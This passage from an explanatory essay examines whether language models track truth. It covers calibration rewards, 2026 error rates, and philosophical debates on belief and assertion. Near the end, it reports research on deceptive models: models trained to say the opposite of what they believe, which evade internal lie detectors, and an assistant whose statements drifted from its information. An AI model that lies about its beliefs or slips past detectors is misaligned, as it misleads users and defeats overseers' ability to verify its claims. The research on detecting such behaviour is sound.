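Calibration improved greatly with almost no loss of accuracy. The main drawback was that the average response to a HotpotQA question grew from 92 tokens to 249. Without the written analysis, the average was 113 tokens, and most of the improvement in calibration remained. In a second experiment with mathematics problems, the confidence reward reduced the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, while accuracy was nearly the same (72.7% instead of 72.9%). A separate network trained to predict whether answers were right did equally well on these problems, but it has to run alongside the main model. Adding a short stage of supervised training improved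 calibration further but reduced accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%.

An ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. When the model gave several incompatible answers to one of these questions, its confidences often added up to more than 100%. These results come from a single base model. The proof concerns the best possible reward, which training may not reach.

The stated confidence is also a prediction of whether the checker will mark the answer correct. If a tenth of the reference answers were wrong, the best q would account for the chance that the model was right and the reference was wrong. Since p² is never negative, this reward gives a model no reason to withhold an answer. Kalai and colleagues object that a model could be perfectly calibrated while giving only false answers, each with a confidence of 0%, and that some users ignore such warnings. A developer could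 address this by hiding every answer with a stated confidence below L/(1 + L), with L chosen to suit the application.

### Error rates in 2026

The error rates of the four larger models can also be calculated from their scores in the *Nature* experiment. With L = 1, a model's score is its share of right answers minus its share of wrong ones, so its accuracy minus its score is its share of wrong answers. The next table gives the results for the closed rubric, in percent. Because the published scores have only two decimals, each figure could be off by a point or so.

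| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, with check | No answer, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 20 | 46 |

The researchers ran these tests in February 2026 with default settings, and all four companies have released newer models since. An error here is an answer that GPT-4.1, the grader, marked as disagreeing with the reference. The questions are deliberately hard, such as which years a particular Mexican politician was vice president, so 28% and 47% are not estimates of the share of false statements in ordinary use. Most errors that remain with the check are consistent wrong answers, which this method can't detect.

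The ranking depends on L, the penalty for an error. GPT-5 is well ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 on accuracy, but with L = 1 Claude scores slightly higher, at 0.07 to GPT-5's 0.05. With L = 3, the same answers would score −0.53 for Claude and −0.83 for GPT-5.

*AbstentionBench* counts any definite answer to an unanswerable question as a failure. Its judge, a small Llama model, agreed with human labels in 88% of cases. SimpleQA has no unanswerable questions, so a model that recalled every obscure date correctly would have an error rate of zero there but could still invent answers to questions that can't be answered.

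## Whether an objective without truth implies a model without truth

Neither the cross-entropy loss nor a reward has a term for whether a claim is true, though rewards from a checker come close. Some critics conclude that a language model can have no notion of truth. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. The training objective never mentions truth.
2. A system acquires only what its objective mentions.
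3. Therefore, the model has no notion of truth.

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan came close to this argument in 2022. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) quotes him as writing that a bare language model doesn't "really" know anything because it only predicts sequences, and that its internal mechanisms "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth" of those sequences. He doesn't state the second premise, but he needs something like it to get from a fact about the objective to a conclusion about the network.

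The first premise is true of pretraining but needs qualifying for later training. Post-training often rewards true answers, if imperfectly, as the philosopher David Chalmers points out in a passage that *Language Without Propositions* (2026) quotes and disputes. A critic can restrict the argument to base models, but even then, whether it works depends on the second premise.

### Natural selection and accurate perception

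The second premise is false as stated. The cross-entropy loss has no term for verbs, yet models learn to make verbs agree with their subjects because this helps them predict the next word. Bender and Koller (2020) cite evidence of this in *Climbing towards NLU*, although they are among the best-known sceptics about whether language models understand anything.

Natural selection is a much older counterexample. It favours whatever leaves more surviving offspring, and accurate perception is not part of that criterion. But a monkey that misjudges the distance to a branch can fall to its death and so leave fewer offspring. Over many generations, selection produced animals that judge distances well. The philosopher W. V. Quine made the same point about learning from experience, writing that creatures who always get it wrong tend to die before they reproduce.

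Levinstein and Herrmann quote Quine and add the example of an investor who cares only about profit but still needs beliefs about which companies will do well. They argue that tracking the truth could likewise be a means of predicting the next token. For example, a system that can add can more easily predict what follows "37 + 15 =".

The analogy refutes the second premise, but it doesn't show that training will produce a model that tracks truth, because selection doesn't always favour accuracy. Suppose a rustle in the grass is a fox 5% of the time, and a rabbit loses 100 units by being caught, 1 by running away and 2 by stopping to look. On average, a rabbit that ignores every rustle loses 5 units, one that looks first and runs only from foxes loses 2.05, and one that always runs loses 1. The rabbit that always runs does best, and it doesn't need to be able to tell whether a fox is there.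 Levinstein and Herrmann cite evolutionary models in which an agent does better not to learn from its surroundings, and others in which it benefits from misperceiving what is at stake.

The analogy is also imperfect because monkeys' beliefs about a branch don't change where it is, whereas the text a model learns to predict in pretraining includes mistakes. Accuracy about the world therefore helps the model predict text only to the extent that the text depends on the world. This fits the experiments with small models, in which training could favour correct answers over random errors but usually not over a consistent false rule.

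### What the objective leaves open

These objections don't refute the weaker premise that nothing in the objective guarantees that a model will track the truth or state it. That premise leaves open whether the model has a notion of truth, and finding out requires examining the model.

A network can represent the truth without always outputting it. Even if it represented Canberra as Australia's capital, it would reach the lowest loss only by giving "Sydney" a probability equal to how often that word follows the same context in the training text. The loss determines the best output probabilities but not how the network computes them. Levinstein and Herrmann borrow Quine's image of gardeners trimming bushes with different twigs into identical elephants. Similarly, two networks could have the same outputs, and therefore the same loss, while only one of them contains anything that corresponds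 to truth.

The original argument runs together four questions:

- whether the objective contains truth
- whether the model represents truth
- whether that representation governs what the model says
- whether the model asserts anything at all

We can tell whether the objective contains truth just by reading the formulas. The other three questions require evidence about the model, a philosophical standard, or both.

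### Whether text alone can teach meaning

A model can't represent a claim as true without representing the claim, and Bender and Koller deny that text alone can teach a model to do this. Their argument doesn't depend on the premise that a system acquires only what its objective mentions. It is about the data, which they think lack the necessary information. They use "form" for the observable marks or sounds of a language and define meaning as a relation

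M ⊆ E × I

Bender and Koller define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that the expression can convey. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e. The intent concerns something outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants open. A second relation links expressions to their conventional meanings, which must have an interpretation, such as a way to test their truth against a model of the world. They argue that a system trained only on form can learn neither relation.

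In Bender and Koller's best-known thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus that has never seen anything on the islands taps the cable and learns to predict one person's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers in that person's place. The octopus handles small talk well. When the other castaway describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it replies "Cool idea, great job!" because similar messages used to get that reply. But when a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help. Bender and Koller argue that listening for longer wouldn't have solved the problem, because people constantly have new things to communicate.

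Bender and Koller give a similar example with software. A model trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, but on no data about what the programs do when they run, and then has to execute a program. They admit that this test is unfair, and say that the unfairness shows what the training data lack.

The argument has not predicted the behaviour of later models well. When Bender and Koller asked GPT-2 the bear question, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Current assistants give sensible advice in such cases and can often work out what a short program will output. However, their training includes more than text alone. Bender and Koller accept that a system might learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, or from conversations with signs of whether communication succeeded. They also accept that unit tests, which pair a program's inputs with its expected outputs,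 could provide partial grounding for a learner equipped to interpret them. Human ratings and rewards for passing tests arguably supply this kind of information, so the success of assistants doesn't refute the thesis.

The thesis does apply to base models trained only on text, but no test of their abilities is likely to settle it. Bender and Koller consider a system that is trained only on separate texts in two languages but learns to translate as well as one trained on translations. They write that this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but could also mean that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. If the same reply is available for every task, no performance can count against the thesis.

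### Whether a model represents claims as true

*Language Without Propositions* accepts that a model's vectors can represent the meanings of words but argues that models lack proper representations of whole claims. It distinguishes the truth source problem, that models have no reliable supply of true claims, from the truth representation problem, that they can't represent a claim as true or false. Connecting every word to the right thing in the world would solve neither problem, because correctly connected words can still form a false sentence.

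The article sets a demanding standard for representing a claim. The model must have a separate unit with a truth value or a probability, developers must be able to change that unit without affecting others, and it must be linked to the facts or to a good substitute, such as a curated database. Current models don't meet this standard. In one experiment the article cites, researchers corrected a model that had named Namibia as the capital of Namibia, so that it answered "Windhoek". The correction also made the model less likely to name Moscow as the capital of Russia, which wouldn't happen if it stored each fact separately.

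This is good evidence that the model's representations are entangled, but not that they are absent. The article grants that models represent simple claims in a form spread over many vectors, and that researchers have found directions associated with truth, so its objection is mainly to how models store claims. We credit people with beliefs without requiring them to store each one separately. Separate storage also wouldn't supply a birthday that appears nowhere in the training text, so it can't prevent all false statements. The article presents it as necessary, not sufficient.

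In a second argument, *Language Without Propositions* draws on the philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that we can interpret a speaker as having beliefs only if most of what the speaker holds true is true by our own standards. The paper argues that language models make too many errors to meet this condition. That claim is partly about error rates, and the available figures don't support it. Even on SimpleQA's hard questions, Gemini 3 Pro was right more often than not. Chalmers observes that people also give many wrong answers, and that current systems are consistently right on many subjects.

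Quattrociocchi and colleagues reject, on broader grounds, the idea that models track truth. They describe text generation as a random walk on a graph whose nodes are tokens, with the model's probabilities determining each step. A statement is true only when the probabilities happen to match the facts or when something outside the model constrains them. Larger models estimate the probabilities better, but the process is the same. People, by contrast, get feedback from the world and from each other when their judgements are wrong.

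The contrast with human judgement is fair for a base model answering from memory, but less fair for a model trained by running and scoring the programs it writes. The graph is less convincing as an argument about representation, because it describes only how software samples tokens. A chess game is also a walk on a graph of positions, but that doesn't show whether the player evaluates each position or copies moves from a book.

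Levinstein and Herrmann regard the existence of beliefs in language models as largely an empirical matter, but they think probes are a poor way to find them. A probe trained on labelled statements might detect whether a statement is true and commonly believed, instead of whether it is true. The two are indistinguishable if every true statement in the data is also commonly believed. Relying on logical consistency instead of labels doesn't solve this. For a statement x and any property Q,

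P(x is true and has Q) + P(x is false or lacks Q) = 1

The probabilities of truth and falsehood also add up to one, so checking such sums can't single out truth. When Levinstein and Herrmann applied a consistency method to a Llama model with 33 billion parameters, accuracy ranged from 50%, which is chance, to 57%. The probes had mostly learned which sentences contained a negation.

They suggest a test that depends less on common beliefs. The prompt describes an urn with six yellow balls and four purple ones, and the researchers check whether a probe assigns a probability of 0.4 to the statement "The ball drawn is purple". They can change the numbers as often as they like and always know the right answer.

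Researchers also need a standard for what counts as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, proposed conditions for calling an internal representation belief-like, and Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested models against four of them:

| Condition | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation separates true claims from false ones | Strong in large models |
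| Use | The model's behaviour depends on it | Changing it reliably changed behaviour |
| Coherence | It is consistent across related claims | Moderate |
| Uniformity | It works in the same way across subjects | Found when probes trained on diverse data |

Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have attitudes to claims under some philosophical accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism. Functionalists identify a mental state by its role rather than by what it is made of. Experiments of this kind can show whether a model meets a stated standard, but not that the standard is right. Someone who thinks belief requires perception or consciousness could accept every result in the table and still deny that the model believes anything.

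### Whether the representation governs the answer

Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate the condition of use with a man who forecasts share prices entirely from his uncle's advice. The uncle is always wrong, so the nephew predicts the opposite of what he says. The forecasts are accurate, but the uncle doesn't believe them and invests his own money against them. Similarly, a probe can extract right answers from vectors that the model uses differently or not at all.

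Researchers can test whether a model uses its representation of truth by changing the representation and seeing whether the model's answer changes. The results of Mendozza and Søgaard are evidence that the answer does change. But a strong artificial change might affect an answer even if the representation normally has little influence, so these results don't show how often the representation determines what a model says.

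A harder test uses models that say the opposite of what they believe. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) created 13 such models and used their written reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs. Lie detectors based on internal vectors or token probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. A judge that read the reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the verification favoured beliefs that show up in reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

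We therefore need experiments to tell whether a representation governs a model's answers, but the existing ones don't establish a general rule. There may not be a general rule, since training can change how closely a model's claims follow its information, as it did with the shopping assistant in *Machine Bullshit*.

### Whether a model asserts anything

Asserting a claim means, roughly, presenting it as true and being answerable for it. An actor speaks many lines without asserting them. A base model that continues a quiz transcript with "Sydney" plausibly asserts nothing either. Assistants are a harder case because they answer questions directly and people rely on their answers.

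Some philosophers apply Harry Frankfurt's notion of bullshit to everything a chatbot outputs, including its true statements. If a chatbot has no intentions, they argue, it doesn't intend to tell the truth. If it does have intentions, they reflect what its developers designed it to do, which is to produce convincing, humanlike text. In both cases, it produces what look like statements of fact without concern for whether they are true. *Language Without Propositions* argues that human bullshitters understand the distinction between true and false but ignore it, whereas a chatbot has no concept of truth.

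The first half of this argument is sound but shows less than it seems to. A thermometer has no intentions or concern for truth, yet its reading depends on the temperature, and a chatbot's statements could depend on the facts in the same way. The second half relies on a narrow view of what developers design chatbots to do. If a system's function is whatever its training selected it for, then part of the function of a model rewarded for correct answers is to answer correctly. The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue similarly that training on human preferences selects internal states that help a model meet norms such as factual accuracy. Indifference to truth therefore describes pretraining better than it describes later training that rewards correct answers.

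Bender and Koller emphasise the reader's part. The castaway takes the octopus's praise as sincere because people who write English sentences usually mean something by them. Quattrociocchi and colleagues coined the word "Epistemia" for a related condition, in which plausible language replaces evaluation and people feel they know something without having judged it. This can happen whatever the model represents. A patient who takes the wrong dose because of a fluent answer suffers the same harm whether or not the model asserted anything.

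No experiment can settle whether a model makes assertions until we decide what assertion requires. If it requires an intention to inform, evidence about the model's internal representations and how they are used is relevant. If it requires being answerable for a claim, then whether the model makes assertions depends more on how people treat the system and its developer than on anything inside the network.
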